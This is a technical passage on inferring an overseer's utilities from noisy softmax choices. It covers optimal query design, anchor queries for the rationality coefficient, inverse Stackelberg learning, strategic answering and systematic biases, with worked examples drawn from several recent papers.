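The best way to divide 100 questions is 60 ordinary queries and 40 anchors, which gives a relative standard error of about 38%. With 90 ordinary queries and 10 anchors, the error is 53%. If the assistant stops at 100 anchors and keeps asking about A and B forever, the error levels off at 15%.

This changes when many comparisons share one λ. An assistant estimating the values of fifty reports can then reuse the same anchors for all of them, so anchors should take up a smaller share of the questions.

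### Turning a matrix into a score

With several weights to learn, one set of queries may be better for some weights and worse for others, so the assistant needs a way to reduce the information matrix to a single number. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, lists the three standard choices:

- *D-optimality* maximises the determinant of the information, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights.
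- *A-optimality* minimises the trace of the inverse, which is the sum of the variances.
- *E-optimality* maximises the smallest eigenvalue, which improves the direction the assistant knows least about.

Suppose that λw is (1, 1) and the assistant can ask two kinds of query. A trade-off query sets one extra unit of thoroughness against one extra unit of brevity. The overseer is indifferent, and her answers are informative about the difference between the two weights. A bundle query sets one extra unit of both against neither. She picks the bundle 88% of the time, and her answers are informative about the sum of the weights. Each trade-off query adds 0.5 to the information in its direction, and each bundle query adds 0.21 in the other. The criteria divide 20 queries as follows:

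| Criterion | Trade-off queries | Bundle queries |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | 10 | 10 |
| A-optimality | 8 | 12 |
| E-optimality | 6 | 14 |
| Largest trace of the information itself | 20 | 0 |

Some papers call the criterion in the last row A-optimality, but A-optimality is a different criterion. The one in the last row selects only the comparisons that are most informative individually, and in this example those comparisons never reveal the sum of the weights. Always asking the query whose choice probability is closest to 50% has the same problem.

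The confusion matters more when λ is also unknown. With ordinary queries alone, the determinant and smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix are then zero for every design, and the trace of its inverse is undefined. An assistant using any of these three standard criteria would notice a problem. But the trace of the information matrix itself keeps rising with every answer, even though the answers do nothing to separate λ from w.

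For D-optimality there is a convenient rule for adding one query at a time. If Σ is the inverse of the information so far, a query with feature difference x raises the logarithm of the determinant by

log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx).

The factor xᵀΣx is large when the assistant is unsure about the utility gap, and p(1 − p) is large when the overseer finds the choice close. Repeating a query reduces xᵀΣx, so the rule automatically moves on to different comparisons.

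In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues give an example of how many queries an optimal design can save. Suppose only one of L available questions gives any information about a certain feature. Random selection picks that question once in L tries on average, so with a thousand questions it is almost useless for learning the feature, whereas an optimal design asks the question often. They also extend a classical theorem to queries that offer a list of items. In their setting, the D-optimal design also minimises the worst prediction error over the available lists, and it needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists for d features.

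### Designing queries without knowing the answer

There is an obvious circularity in all this. The best anchor has d = 2.4/λ, which requires knowing λ, and the best ordinary queries depend on p, which requires knowing w as well. The usual remedy is to alternate between asking and designing:

1. Ask a small, varied set of ordinary queries and anchors of several sizes.
2. Estimate λ from the anchors and λw from the other answers, by maximum likelihood.
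3. Calculate p for each candidate query from these estimates, and pick the batch that scores best on the chosen criterion.
4. Ask that batch and re-estimate everything from all the answers so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the standard errors are small enough or the overseer has had enough.

Suppose the assistant knows only that λ is between 0.6 and 3 per hour. It begins with 30 anchors, ten each with savings of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. If λ is 0.6, nearly all the information comes from the four-hour anchors. If λ is 3, most of it comes from the one-hour anchors. The standard error of log λ is a little over 0.43 in both cases, so the pilot typically estimates λ to within a factor of about 1.5.

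That is good enough to choose the remaining anchors, because an anchor that misses the ideal size by a factor of 1.5 still provides over 70% of the maximum information. After 70 more anchors, the standard error will be between 0.17 and 0.19, compared with 0.15 for an assistant that had known λ from the start.

The loop's weakness is that it designs queries assuming its model is correct. Once the assistant is confident about λ, it will put every anchor at the same size. A single choice rate fits softmax perfectly for some λ, so the assistant can no longer use the answers to test whether doubling the difference doubles the log-odds. Keeping some anchors at other sizes seems wise, though it slightly reduces precision.

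Fisher information is also a local measure, calculated at one assumed value of the parameters, so it can mislead early on. Suppose the assistant thinks the log-odds that the overseer picks A over B are equally likely to be 5 or −5. Her answer will provide 0.94 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about which value is right. If the assistant instead thinks the log-odds are equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, her answer will provide only about 0.002 bits. Yet the assistant predicts an even split either way, so p(1 − p), the Fisher information at its average guess, is 0.25 in both cases.

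The Stanford slides describe an alternative for this situation. The assistant chooses the query with the highest *mutual information*, which is its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the overseer's preferences. This favours questions that are hard for the assistant to predict and easy for the overseer to answer, but it still cannot separate λ from w.

### When the information is nearly singular

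An invertible Fisher information matrix does not guarantee a usable estimate. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton mentions weak identifiability as a more general problem that arises because data are always finite. Here it arises whenever the anchors are too few or too small.

Suppose λ is 3 per hour and, to save the overseer's time, the assistant uses anchors that differ by only five minutes. Then t is 0.25 and she picks the quicker form 56% of the time. λ is identified in principle, but after 100 answers the standard error of log λ is 0.81, a factor of more than two in either direction. There is also a chance of about 9% that she picks the slower form more often, which would make the estimate of λ negative. The assistant would need nearly 2,900 such answers to match the precision of 100 answers to anchors of the best size.

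The Fisher information matrix from ordinary queries can also be nearly singular when two features are hard to separate, as when longer reports are almost always more thorough. The assistant can reduce this problem by looking for a short thorough report or a long careless one to ask about, but no similar choice of ordinary queries helps it identify λ.

Software often hides the problem by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, which corresponds to a prior belief that the parameters are not too large. In the one-feature example, where every entry was 0.617, adding 0.01 to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible. But the variance along (w, −λ) stays at 1/0.01 = 100 however many ordinary queries the overseer answers. Only the prior separates λ from w in the resulting estimate. A simple test is to change the constant and see whether the estimate moves.

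### Query design in practice

Shen, Sun and Ton used D-optimality to choose which pairs of language-model responses to label when training a reward model. The reward model is a neural network whose full information matrix would be unwieldy, so they treated the output of its last hidden layer as the features and the final layer's weights as w. After each batch of labels they retrained the network and recalculated p.

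They compared eight selection rules on two datasets of prompts, about harmlessness and helpfulness, with responses from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a rule selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. The D-optimal rules gave more accurate rankings of responses for the same number of labels, and varied less between runs, than alternatives that included choosing pairs at random, those with a predicted preference closest to 50%, or those with the largest predicted difference. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better, as expected if the quality of the design depends on the current estimate's quality.

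Shen and colleagues get their labels from existing reward models, so their experiment does not test whether the method suits human labellers. They fix λ at 1 and leave the final weights free, so the learned weights would double if a labeller became twice as consistent. They measure success by the ranking of responses and the quality of the best one out of 500, and neither measure can show whether the labeller had become more reliable or had come to care more.

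*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, by Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), applies similar ideas to learning a person's taste in images. Their system builds four image prompts in six steps, and at each step the user picks the best of four images. To avoid the circularity, they design the queries before seeing any answers and replace every choice probability with 1/4. The information then depends only on how spread out the four options' features are.

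They defend this as an average over possible tastes. For two options, p does average one half if the assistant has no idea which is better, but the information depends on p(1 − p), whose average can be much lower than 0.25. If the log-odds are equally likely to be 2.4 or −2.4, for example, p averages 0.5 but p(1 − p) is 0.08. The approximation works best for a user whose choices are close to random, so it relies on an unstated assumption about λ. With a very consistent user, it will overrate obvious comparisons between very different images. Schacht and colleagues also describe a version that re-estimates the probabilities between batches.

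They tested the method with GPT-4.1-mini simulating a user who chose images to match one of ten styles. After 50 training rounds, the learned preferences predicted 60.4% of the model's later choices, compared with 51.1% when the queries were random and 25% for guessing. The difference between the two methods ranged from a gain of 28 points for cyberpunk to a loss of 23 points for forest scenes, and random queries did better in three of the ten styles. The average gain was about 9 points, with a standard error across styles of about 5, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

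Schacht and colleagues absorb λ into the preference weights. In their simulations with known preferences, they scored the result by the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, which ignores their length. That is sensible for ranking images, but the method could score perfectly and still leave the strength of the user's preferences completely unknown.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate a noise scale, which is 1/λ. They study a person choosing between lotteries, such as a 35% chance of $32,800 or a 40% chance of $7,800, and estimate her utility for each possible prize along with the noise. They can estimate both because they set the utility of nothing to 0 and that of the top prize, $100,000, to 1. This scale is a convention. Chen and Liu acknowledge that her choices do not identify utility and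 noise separately, so their λ is measured per unit of utility, where one unit is how much she values $100,000 over nothing.

The design criterion avoids the circularity by leaving out p(1 − p). It represents each query by a vector of the differences between the two lotteries in the probability of each prize, and takes the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix built from those vectors. The assistant can calculate this from the lotteries alone, without guessing the person's tastes. If the eigenvalue is zero, some combination of utilities has no effect on her answers to these queries. If it is positive, the smallest eigenvalue of the true Fisher information is also positive, as long as her choice probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1. A new query helps most when its vector points in the direction that earlier queries have covered least.

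In simulations with 200 prizes and 1,000 queries, the average error was 1.62 when the smallest eigenvalue was positive and 2.57 when it was zero. The better designs reached an error of 2.57 after 500 to 600 queries. These are errors in λU, so they do not measure how well the method recovers λ itself.

The simulated person was also very noisy. With the noise scale set to 10, she picks a certain $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Every true value of λU then lies between 0 and 0.1, so an estimator that ignored her answers and returned zero for every prize would have an error of at most 1.41, lower than either design achieved. The comparison supports covering every direction, but a test with a more reliable chooser would be more informative about how many queries a real person would need to answer.

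Chen and Liu also tried fixing the noise scale in advance at 1 or 100 when the true value was 10. The errors then hardly fell, even with 5,000 queries, whereas they shrank steadily when the method estimated the noise. Fixing λ was harmless for Shen and colleagues because their weights could rescale to compensate. The utilities in Chen and Liu's model can't, because their scale is already fixed at 0 and 1. Fixing either the utility scale or λ is only a choice of units, but fixing both assumes a level of reliability that may not match the person's.

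## Learning an objective by changing the situation the overseer faces

Besides choosing which options to offer the overseer, the assistant can learn about her by keeping the options the same and changing what they are worth to her. Suppose she receives a draft every day and either accepts it or checks it herself. The assistant announces in advance what share of its drafts it will write carefully rather than quickly, but she cannot tell which kind she has received without checking. Checking mostly wastes her time if nearly all the drafts are careful, but is worthwhile if most are quick. The assistant can vary the share and infer her utilities from how her behaviour changes.

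Game theorists call this a *repeated Stackelberg game*. In each round, a *leader* commits to a strategy, which may be a random mixture of actions, and a *follower* sees the strategy and responds. The leader doesn't know the follower's utilities, so it may choose a strategy partly to learn about them from the response. In much of the research, the leader and follower are opponents, such as rangers and the poachers they patrol against. Those leaders try to predict the follower's behavior so that they can pursue their own goals, whereas the assistant tries to adopt the follower's goals.

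Let x(i) be the probability that the leader takes action i, and V(i, j) the follower's utility from response j when it does. A softmax follower gives response j with probability proportional to

exp(λ Σ x(i)V(i, j)),

where the sum runs over the leader's actions. The log-odds between two responses are therefore λ times their average difference in utility, and the leader controls the weights in that average.

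### Why one situation can be too few

Suppose λ is 2 per hour, checking a quick draft is worth one hour more to the overseer than accepting it, and checking a careful draft is worth half an hour less than accepting it. A second overseer has these values the other way round, perhaps because she thinks quick drafts are not worth fixing and careful ones deserve perfecting.

| Share of careful drafts | How often she checks | How often the reversed overseer checks |
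|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 27% |
| 50% | 62% | 62% |
| 100% | 27% | 88% |

An assistant that always writes half its drafts carefully can observe its overseer for years without learning which overseer it has. If it then tries to reduce how much she has to check, it may pick the wrong kind of draft.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that any learner that observes only one situation can fail, however much data it collects. For any fixed mixture of two leader actions, they construct two followers with opposite preferences who both respond to it 50–50. A leader who wants one particular response should always take the first action against one follower and the second against the other. Whatever it does, its losses against the two add up to at least 1/(1 + exp(−λ)) − 1/2. With λ = 1, it must lose at least about 0.12 against one of them, out of a maximum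 payoff of 1.

The proof resembles that of Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound, which also pairs two explanations that no observation can separate. But the ambiguity here is much milder, because both followers obey softmax, the leader knows λ, and the leader can tell the followers apart by observing them in a second situation.

### How many situations are enough

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove that a leader with m actions needs only m situations to learn the objective if it sees the exact response probabilities in each. The simplest method is to take each action on its own. With only quick drafts, the overseer checks 88% of the time, so the log-odds are 2, and dividing by λ gives the gain of one hour. With only careful drafts, the log-odds are −1 and the gain is −0.5 hours. Any m mixtures of the actions also work, as long as none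 is a weighted sum of the others. The number of situations needed doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, n, because each situation supplies n − 1 log-odds.

A perfect maximiser would reveal much less. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one response is always slightly worse for the follower:

| Leader's action | Response A: leader's payoff, follower's utility | Response B: leader's payoff, follower's utility |
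|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| 2 | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfectly rational follower always picks B, so the leader never learns whether A is worth 0.9 to the follower or nothing. The leader doesn't need to know, because action 2 earns it 1.1 either way. But a softmax follower with λ = 7.6, an estimate that Wu and colleagues cite from experiments on people, picks A 32% of the time. The leader can infer from this rate how small the gap in value between A and B is. These choices of A also change what the leader should do, since action 2 now loses 30.8 on average and action 1 gains 32.5. Action 2 is better only if λ is above about 69.

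Wu and colleagues assume throughout that the leader knows λ. They cite experiments that put it between 4 and 16 for utilities between 0 and 1. Their formula for the follower's utilities multiplies the whole matrix by 1/λ, so a leader that assumes λ = 4 when the true value is 16 will make every difference in utility four times too large. This error is harmless for predicting an opponent's responses, but not for estimating how much time a check saves the overseer.

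Even if the assistant knew λ, the overseer's responses would determine her utilities only up to a separate constant for each of the assistant's actions, as with separate groups of queries that share no option. The assistant can therefore learn that checking a quick draft is worth an hour more to her than accepting it, but not whether she would rather receive careful drafts. Wu and colleagues call a matrix with such constants added "just as good" as the true one, which is right for a leader with its own payoffs. But for an assistant trying to please her, the missing constants may be the most important part of her utilities.

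A shared option again removes the ambiguity if it is worth the same to her whatever the assistant does. One example is discarding the draft unread and writing the report herself.

### How many responses are enough

A real leader sees single responses instead of probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove that the number it needs is of the order of

m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

to bring the average error in V down to ε/λ with probability 1 − δ, ignoring the constants that responses can't reveal. Here ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of any response in the situations the leader tries. It matters because the method takes logarithms, so mistaking a 1% response for a 2% one does as much damage as mistaking 30% for 60%. Earlier algorithms that learn from perfectly rational followers can need exponentially many observations in the worst case.

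The paper's subtitle is "the Blessing of Bounded Rationality", but bounded rationality helps only up to a point. If two responses differ in utility by 0.5, then by the formula the leader needs about five times as many responses at λ = 1, and about 22 times as many at λ = 16, to estimate V as accurately as at λ = 4. The same trade-off determines the best size for an anchor query.

When a follower gives the same response to an action nearly every time, Wu and colleagues suggest that the leader replace that action with an equal mixture of it and a random strategy, hoping to find a situation where the follower's responses vary. In their simulations this helped at high λ, but the benefit shrank as the follower approached perfect rationality.

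They tested only simulated followers, in randomly generated games. With ten leader actions, taking each one repeatedly gave better estimates than spreading the same number of observations over 100 to 10,000 random mixtures of the actions. This is encouraging for use with people, who may find it hard to judge what a mixture implies. But their comparison of games of different sizes used ten million responses per game, which is less encouraging.

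### Choosing the next situation

The leader needs fewer responses if it chooses each situation based on the earlier responses. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, do this with Fisher information. They assume the leader knows λ and the general form of the follower's costs, but not some of the parameters. In each round, the leader re-estimates those parameters by maximum likelihood, as in the loop for designing queries, and then takes the action that would provide the most Fisher information if the estimate were correct. It compares actions by the determinant, smallest eigenvalue or trace of their information matrices.

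Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true parameters. If one action is the most informative and its information matrix is invertible, the errors also approach a normal distribution whose covariance is that matrix's inverse divided by the number of rounds.

Their rule depends only on the information in the next response, not on what the leader has already learned. As the estimates stabilize, the leader therefore ends up repeating a single action. This looks like the trap in Bergerault and colleagues' lemma. Chen and colleagues avoid it by assuming that every action alone can distinguish the true parameters from all others. The assumption is reasonable for their simulated followers, who respond with a pair of numbers on a continuous scale. It fails for an overseer who can only accept or check, because any one share of careful drafts gives one equation for two unknown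 gains. The determinant and the smallest eigenvalue would then be zero for every share, so neither could guide the choice of share.

In their simulations, the leader chose two numbers between 10 and 100 in each round and tried to learn three parameters, with λ set to 1. Over 50 runs of 20 rounds, all three criteria gave less variable estimates than choosing actions at random. Chen and colleagues then simulated a leader with costs of its own, which minimised its expected cost minus an information bonus that shrank over time. They compared it over 300 runs with a leader that always took the action with the lowest expected cost under its current estimates. After 20 rounds, the exploring leader's estimates varied much less. By round 100 the difference had mostly disappeared, as one would expect when every action is informative. The early rounds may matter most for an overseer with limited patience.

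This simulated leader didn't need to be told λ. In most of the models so far, an unknown λ makes the information matrix singular whatever the assistant asks. But Chen and colleagues' leader knows exactly how the follower's costs depend on the product of the two players' actions. This known part fixes the scale of the costs, because multiplying all the costs by k would change it. The follower's average response depends on the unknown parameters but not on λ, and the spread of the responses depends on both. A leader could therefore estimate λ as well, provided that it is right about the part of the costs it claims to know.

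### A rule that keeps moving

Bergerault and colleagues also assume a known λ, but they give more weight to information about what the leader still doesn't know. If G is the information collected so far and I(x) is what strategy x would add, their algorithm picks the x with the largest trace of G⁻¹I(x). An assistant that had written half its drafts carefully for a month would know the sum of the two gains but not their difference, so the rule would move it towards all-quick or all-careful drafts. Before applying this rule, the algorithm runs a warm-up phase with a spread of actions planned as if the follower were indifferent.

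The measure of success is the reward the leader loses by planning with the estimated utilities instead of the true ones. With d unknown weights and K rounds after the warm-up, this loss is at most on the order of d/√K with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors and treating λ and the size of the weights as fixed.

They also prove that no method can do much better. For any way of choosing situations, there is a game in which the expected loss is at least √(d/K)/44 times the leader's largest reward, if d is at least 32 and K is at least 4d. In the hard case, the leader has d actions, and the follower is indifferent between responses except that one leader action makes one response slightly more attractive. Spreading K rounds over d actions leaves about K/d rounds for each, too few to tell such a weak preference from chance. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many rounds,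 however the leader chooses its actions.

The two bounds depend on K in the same way but differ by a factor of √d, which is 10 when there are a hundred weights. Bergerault and colleagues state that the *expected* loss of their algorithm also matches the lower bound in d. This does not seem to follow from the high-probability bound, which still gives d/√K after averaging over the chance that the bound fails.

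A more practical weakness of the guarantee is that the warm-up grows with exp(2λS), where S is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector. Raising λS from 1 to 4 multiplies this factor by about 400, again because reliable followers rarely err.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a model of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, which other researchers had built from records of elephant movements. Rangers choose a mixture of 23 patrol schedules, and a simulated poacher picks one of 23 places to hunt. The poacher's reward depends on the animals in a place and how well the patrols cover it. The three weights in this reward are unknown, and λ is about 2.2. Bergerault and colleagues compared six methods over 50 runs.

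The active method matched or beat the others, which included choosing patrols at random and watching the poacher respond to one fixed patrol strategy. Its advantage was small when the rangers kept their original goal and the fixed strategy was the best one for that goal, which a real learner would not know beforehand. The active method did clearly better when the rangers switched to new goals, such as protecting particular areas, because it had seen the poacher respond to more kinds of patrol. The warm-up made little difference here, though the researchers tested only 50 rounds of it or none.

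In another simulation, only one of the leader's actions revealed anything about the follower. The active method found that action quickly, while choosing actions at random did worse as the number of uninformative actions grew. An assistant might face a similar problem if the overseer's priorities show only in unusual circumstances, such as the week before a deadline.

### Learning without knowing λ

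*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that the learner knows λ. The learner is a moderator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each of several players and sees whether they follow the advice. The players know how the moderator draws its recommendations, so a player can infer something from each recommendation about what the others are likely to do. The moderator can therefore change a player's situation without taking part in the game.

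Under their response rule, a player may switch to another action only if it is at least as good as the recommended one, and picks among those actions with probability proportional to exp(λ × gain). A single switch therefore proves that the player finds the new action at least as good. The moderator uses only which switches can happen, not how often they do. This information would reveal nothing under standard softmax, because every action has some chance of being chosen.

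Suppose the assistant recommends that the overseer accept each draft, and varies the share of careful ones. Under this rule she can switch to checking only while careful drafts make up at most two-thirds of the total, the share at which her average gain from checking is zero. The assistant can close in on that share without knowing λ by halving the range of possible values at each step, and so learn that checking a quick draft gains her twice as much as checking a careful one loses her. The method works only if checking is sometimes better and sometimes worse than accepting, because otherwise no share makes the average gain cross zero.

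Alanqary and colleagues prove that this works for almost all games in which no action is at least as good as another in every circumstance and better in some. It recovers each player's utilities up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant for each combination of the other players' actions.

Seeing only the best response is not enough. In their counterexample, a player has four actions, whose utilities depend on which of two actions an opponent takes:

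| Opponent's action | First player's utilities | Second player's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 0, 3, 5, 8 | 0, 2, 6, 8 |
| b₂ | 8, 6.5, 4.5, 0 | 8, 7, 3, 0 |

As b₁ becomes more likely, both players move from the first action to the second, third and fourth at the same odds. But if the moderator recommends the first action, the first player may switch to the third once the odds of b₁ to b₂ reach 0.7, while the second player may do so only once they reach 0.83. The moderator can see this difference because the players sometimes pick an improvement that is not the best one.

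λ still affects how long learning takes. To conclude that a switch *cannot* happen, the moderator has to wait long enough without seeing it. With m actions and utility differences of at most C, it needs up to m exp(λC) ln(1/δ) responses to be right with probability 1 − δ. For two actions and 95% confidence, that is about 120 responses if λC is 3 and 2,400 if it is 6. In practice the moderator therefore needs an upper limit on λ, even though the identification proof does not.

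The response rule is also fragile as a description of people. If an overseer once checks a draft by accident when accepting was better, the method treats this as proof that checking was better. The result also does not determine the scale of her utilities, just as ratios of log-odds do not under standard softmax.

### Strategic answers

In all four papers, the follower responds only to the current round. Bergerault and colleagues' poacher adapts to each new patrol plan but doesn't consider that the rangers are learning from where he hunts. A real poacher who suspected this might avoid his favourite spot until the rangers stopped guarding it.

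An overseer usually knows that her answers will shape the assistant. Suppose half the drafts are careful, so that checking is worth a quarter of an hour to her on average and she checks 62% of the time. Now suppose she believes that each check pushes the assistant to write more carefully, and she values that influence at one hour. The log-odds of checking rise from 0.5 to 2.5, and she checks 92% of the time. An assistant that ignores her motive will conclude that checking itself is worth an hour and a quarter.

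Varying the share of careful drafts does not expose the error if the influence is worth the same to her at every share. The assistant adds an hour to both gains and infers that checking even a careful draft saves her half an hour. The problem is similar to potential shaping, except that here the action leads to a different assistant.

Anchor queries are vulnerable too. The assistant may know that one form takes half an hour longer than another, but not how much she values appearing reliable. If she realises that the forms are a test, she may read them more attentively than she reads technical reports, and the assistant will overestimate λ for the reports.

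An overseer has little reason to mislead an assistant that interprets her correctly, since misleading it would make it pursue goals that are not hers. She has more reason to mislead it if she expects it to misread her. For example, if it assumes too high a λ, it will underestimate how much she cares, and she can sensibly compensate by exaggerating. Overseers who share one assistant also have a reason to exaggerate, because each can gain influence by acting as though she cares more than the others.

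## When errors are systematic rather than softmax noise

An overseer who exaggerates to influence the assistant errs in the same direction every time, and so does one who is honest but consistently mistaken. The softmax model has no term for either kind of error and treats all mistakes as random noise, so an assistant that fits this model to the overseer's answers will attribute any consistent pattern in them to her preferences.

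### A bias towards long reports

Suppose we measure the overseer's utility in hours of her time. Each unit of thoroughness in a report is worth an hour to her, and each page takes her 12 minutes (0.2 hours) to read. But she skims and takes length as a sign of thoroughness, so she credits each page of padding with 0.7 units of thoroughness that it does not contain. With λ = 1 per hour, the log-odds that she picks a draft with a page of padding over the same draft without it are 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so she picks the longer one 62% of the time.

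An assistant that fits softmax to these answers will typically reach the following conclusions:

| Answers | Estimated value of an extra page | 95% confidence interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 minutes | 6 to 54 minutes | −12 minutes |
| 10,000 | 30 minutes | 28 to 32 minutes | −12 minutes |

More data makes the assistant more certain of the wrong answer. The error doesn't show up as a poor fit, because two padded pages produce log-odds of 1 and three produce 1.5, just as they would if she enjoyed length. Anchor queries that compare two forms of equal length don't help. The assistant correctly learns from them that λ is 1, but still concludes that a page is worth half an hour to her.

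The damage grows when the assistant acts on what it has learned. It estimates that 20 pages of padding would leave her ten hours better off, when they would actually leave her four hours worse off.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) warned in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that a model can predict someone's behavior very well and still be wrong about what they value, as with a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. In one of their simulations, an agent ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model with only random noise infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Their model, which allows for temptation, assigns a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café, and this probability rises if the prior gives less weight to high noise.

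The reversal depends on Evans and colleagues including temptation among the possible explanations. If they had included a bias towards vegetarian food instead, the same walks might have supported a different conclusion.

### How small an error can mislead

Even a small bias can matter. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that very mild departures from a behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), set out to describe exactly which departures are harmless.

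Suppose two overseers have weak and opposite preferences, so that one picks draft A over draft B 51% of the time and the other 49%. They behave almost identically, but an assistant that maximises the inferred utility will deliver A to the first and B to the second. A bias that lowers the first overseer's rate of choosing A by two percentage points is therefore enough to make the assistant deliver B to her. If her unbiased rate were 73%, the same bias would only lower the log-odds from about 1.0 to 0.9, and the assistant would still deliver A.

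The harm from such a reversal depends on λ. A choice rate of 51% means log-odds of 0.04. If λ is 1 per hour, the true gap is about two minutes and the mistake hardly matters. If λ is 0.01, the gap is four hours. Small biases are therefore most dangerous when an overseer's answers respond only weakly to large differences in value, as one would expect on difficult material.

### Letting λ vary between queries

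A natural response is to let λ vary between queries, since people are surely more reliable on some questions than on others. But if λ can take any positive value on each query, two-option choices reveal only the order of the overseer's utilities.

For drafts A, B and C, the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 3 for A over C. With a constant λ of 1, utilities of 3, 2 and 0 fit these perfectly. If λ can vary by query, utilities of 10, 9.9 and 0 also fit perfectly. Dividing each log-odds by the utility gap gives λ = 10 for the first query, 0.20 for the second and 0.30 for the third. The same division works for any utilities in the right order. This model rules out only cycles, such as usually picking A over B, B over C and C over A. If λ can also be negative, the choices don't determine even the order of the utilities.

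A variable λ therefore needs restrictions, and these have to come from somewhere other than the choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get them from a language model acting as a judge. For each comparison, the judge estimates the probability D that the response the annotator chose reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient is then

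λ = σ(k(θ − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the level of suspicion at which λ falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a suspicion of 0.1 gives λ = 0.98 and a suspicion of 0.9 gives λ = 0.02.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke errors such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. They paired each correct answer with a biased one and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, with about 29,000 questions, a language model trained on these preferences gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. With any fixed λ, the rate fell to about 2%.

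A short calculation explains why no fixed value works. Let r be the learned score of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. For every four annotators, the slope of the log-likelihood at r = 0 is

(λ(correct) − 3λ(biased))/2,

so the correct answer ends up with the higher score only if its coefficient is more than three times as large. When the two coefficients are equal, the majority wins whatever their value. This is also why the judge has to assess the chosen answer and not just the question. A coefficient that depended only on the question would be the same for both answers.

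As Horter and colleagues acknowledge, the result is a way of weighting evidence and no longer a model of how people choose. If the correct answer is better by one unit and the coefficients are 0.98 and 0.02, the formula gives the correct answer a 73% chance of being picked and the biased one 49.5%, which add up to more than 100%. A low λ also only discards an answer and can't turn a choice of the padded report into evidence against padding, so the method needs some annotators who avoid the bias.

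The method also needs labelled examples. Horter and colleagues tuned k and θ on questions with known answers, and used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where they were consistently wrong. Training with the variable λ rather than a fixed one improved accuracy by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time. The method looks promising where mistakes are easy to recognise, but a judge may find it much harder to tell whether an overseer's liking for long reports is a mistake.

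### A separate coefficient for each feature

An overseer may be reliable about some features of a report and careless about others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own coefficient on each query, so that the probability of picking an option is proportional to

exp(Σ λ(l) w(l) φ(l)),

where φ(l) is the amount of feature l in the option and w(l) is how much the person values it. Setting λ(l) to zero means that she did not attend to that feature.

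Only the products λ(l)w(l) appear in the formula. If missing caveats don't affect the overseer's choices, she may not care about caveats (w = 0), or she may care a lot but not have looked for them (λ = 0). The assistant could learn the relative importance of the features if they all shared a single λ, but it can't when each feature has its own.

Merker and colleagues avoid the problem by trying to control attention instead of estimating it. In their method, a robot works out from a person's demonstrations which features the person neglected. It then asks for comparisons that differ in those features and tells the person to focus on them. When it gives this instruction, it sets λ to a fixed positive value for the named features and to zero for the rest.

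They tested this with 12 people, who were told what a robot carrying coffee should do and then answered ten queries for each of two tasks. The targeted queries and the instructions each improved the learned reward significantly, and combining them improved it further. They gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether it could find them on its own.

In simulations where only one feature had been neglected, performance with the instructions peaked after a few queries and then declined. Someone who attends only to the robot's distance from a person provides no information about how to trade that distance against keeping the cup upright. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Similarly, if an assistant asked its overseer to ignore length and she managed to, her answers would no longer reflect her bias, but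 they also wouldn't show how much she dislikes reading extra pages.

### Similar options and unrestricted noise

Some systematic departures from softmax are easier to detect. Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when options resemble each other, as in Pitis's example of ten paraphrases and one different response. It fails because the overseer's errors on similar options are correlated, while the derivation of softmax from noisy perception requires them to be independent. If she overrates one draft because of its confident tone, she will overrate its paraphrase too.

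The overseer treats near-copies as a single option, so an assistant that generates many similar drafts can create an apparent preference for the one that is different. Asking the overseer to compare the same drafts two at a time would expose the error.

Dropping the softmax formula and letting the errors follow any distribution makes the model too flexible. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, even with strong restrictions on the errors, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game, meaning any game that can be written as a table of payoffs. A close fit is then no evidence for the model, and testing it requires further assumptions about the noise.

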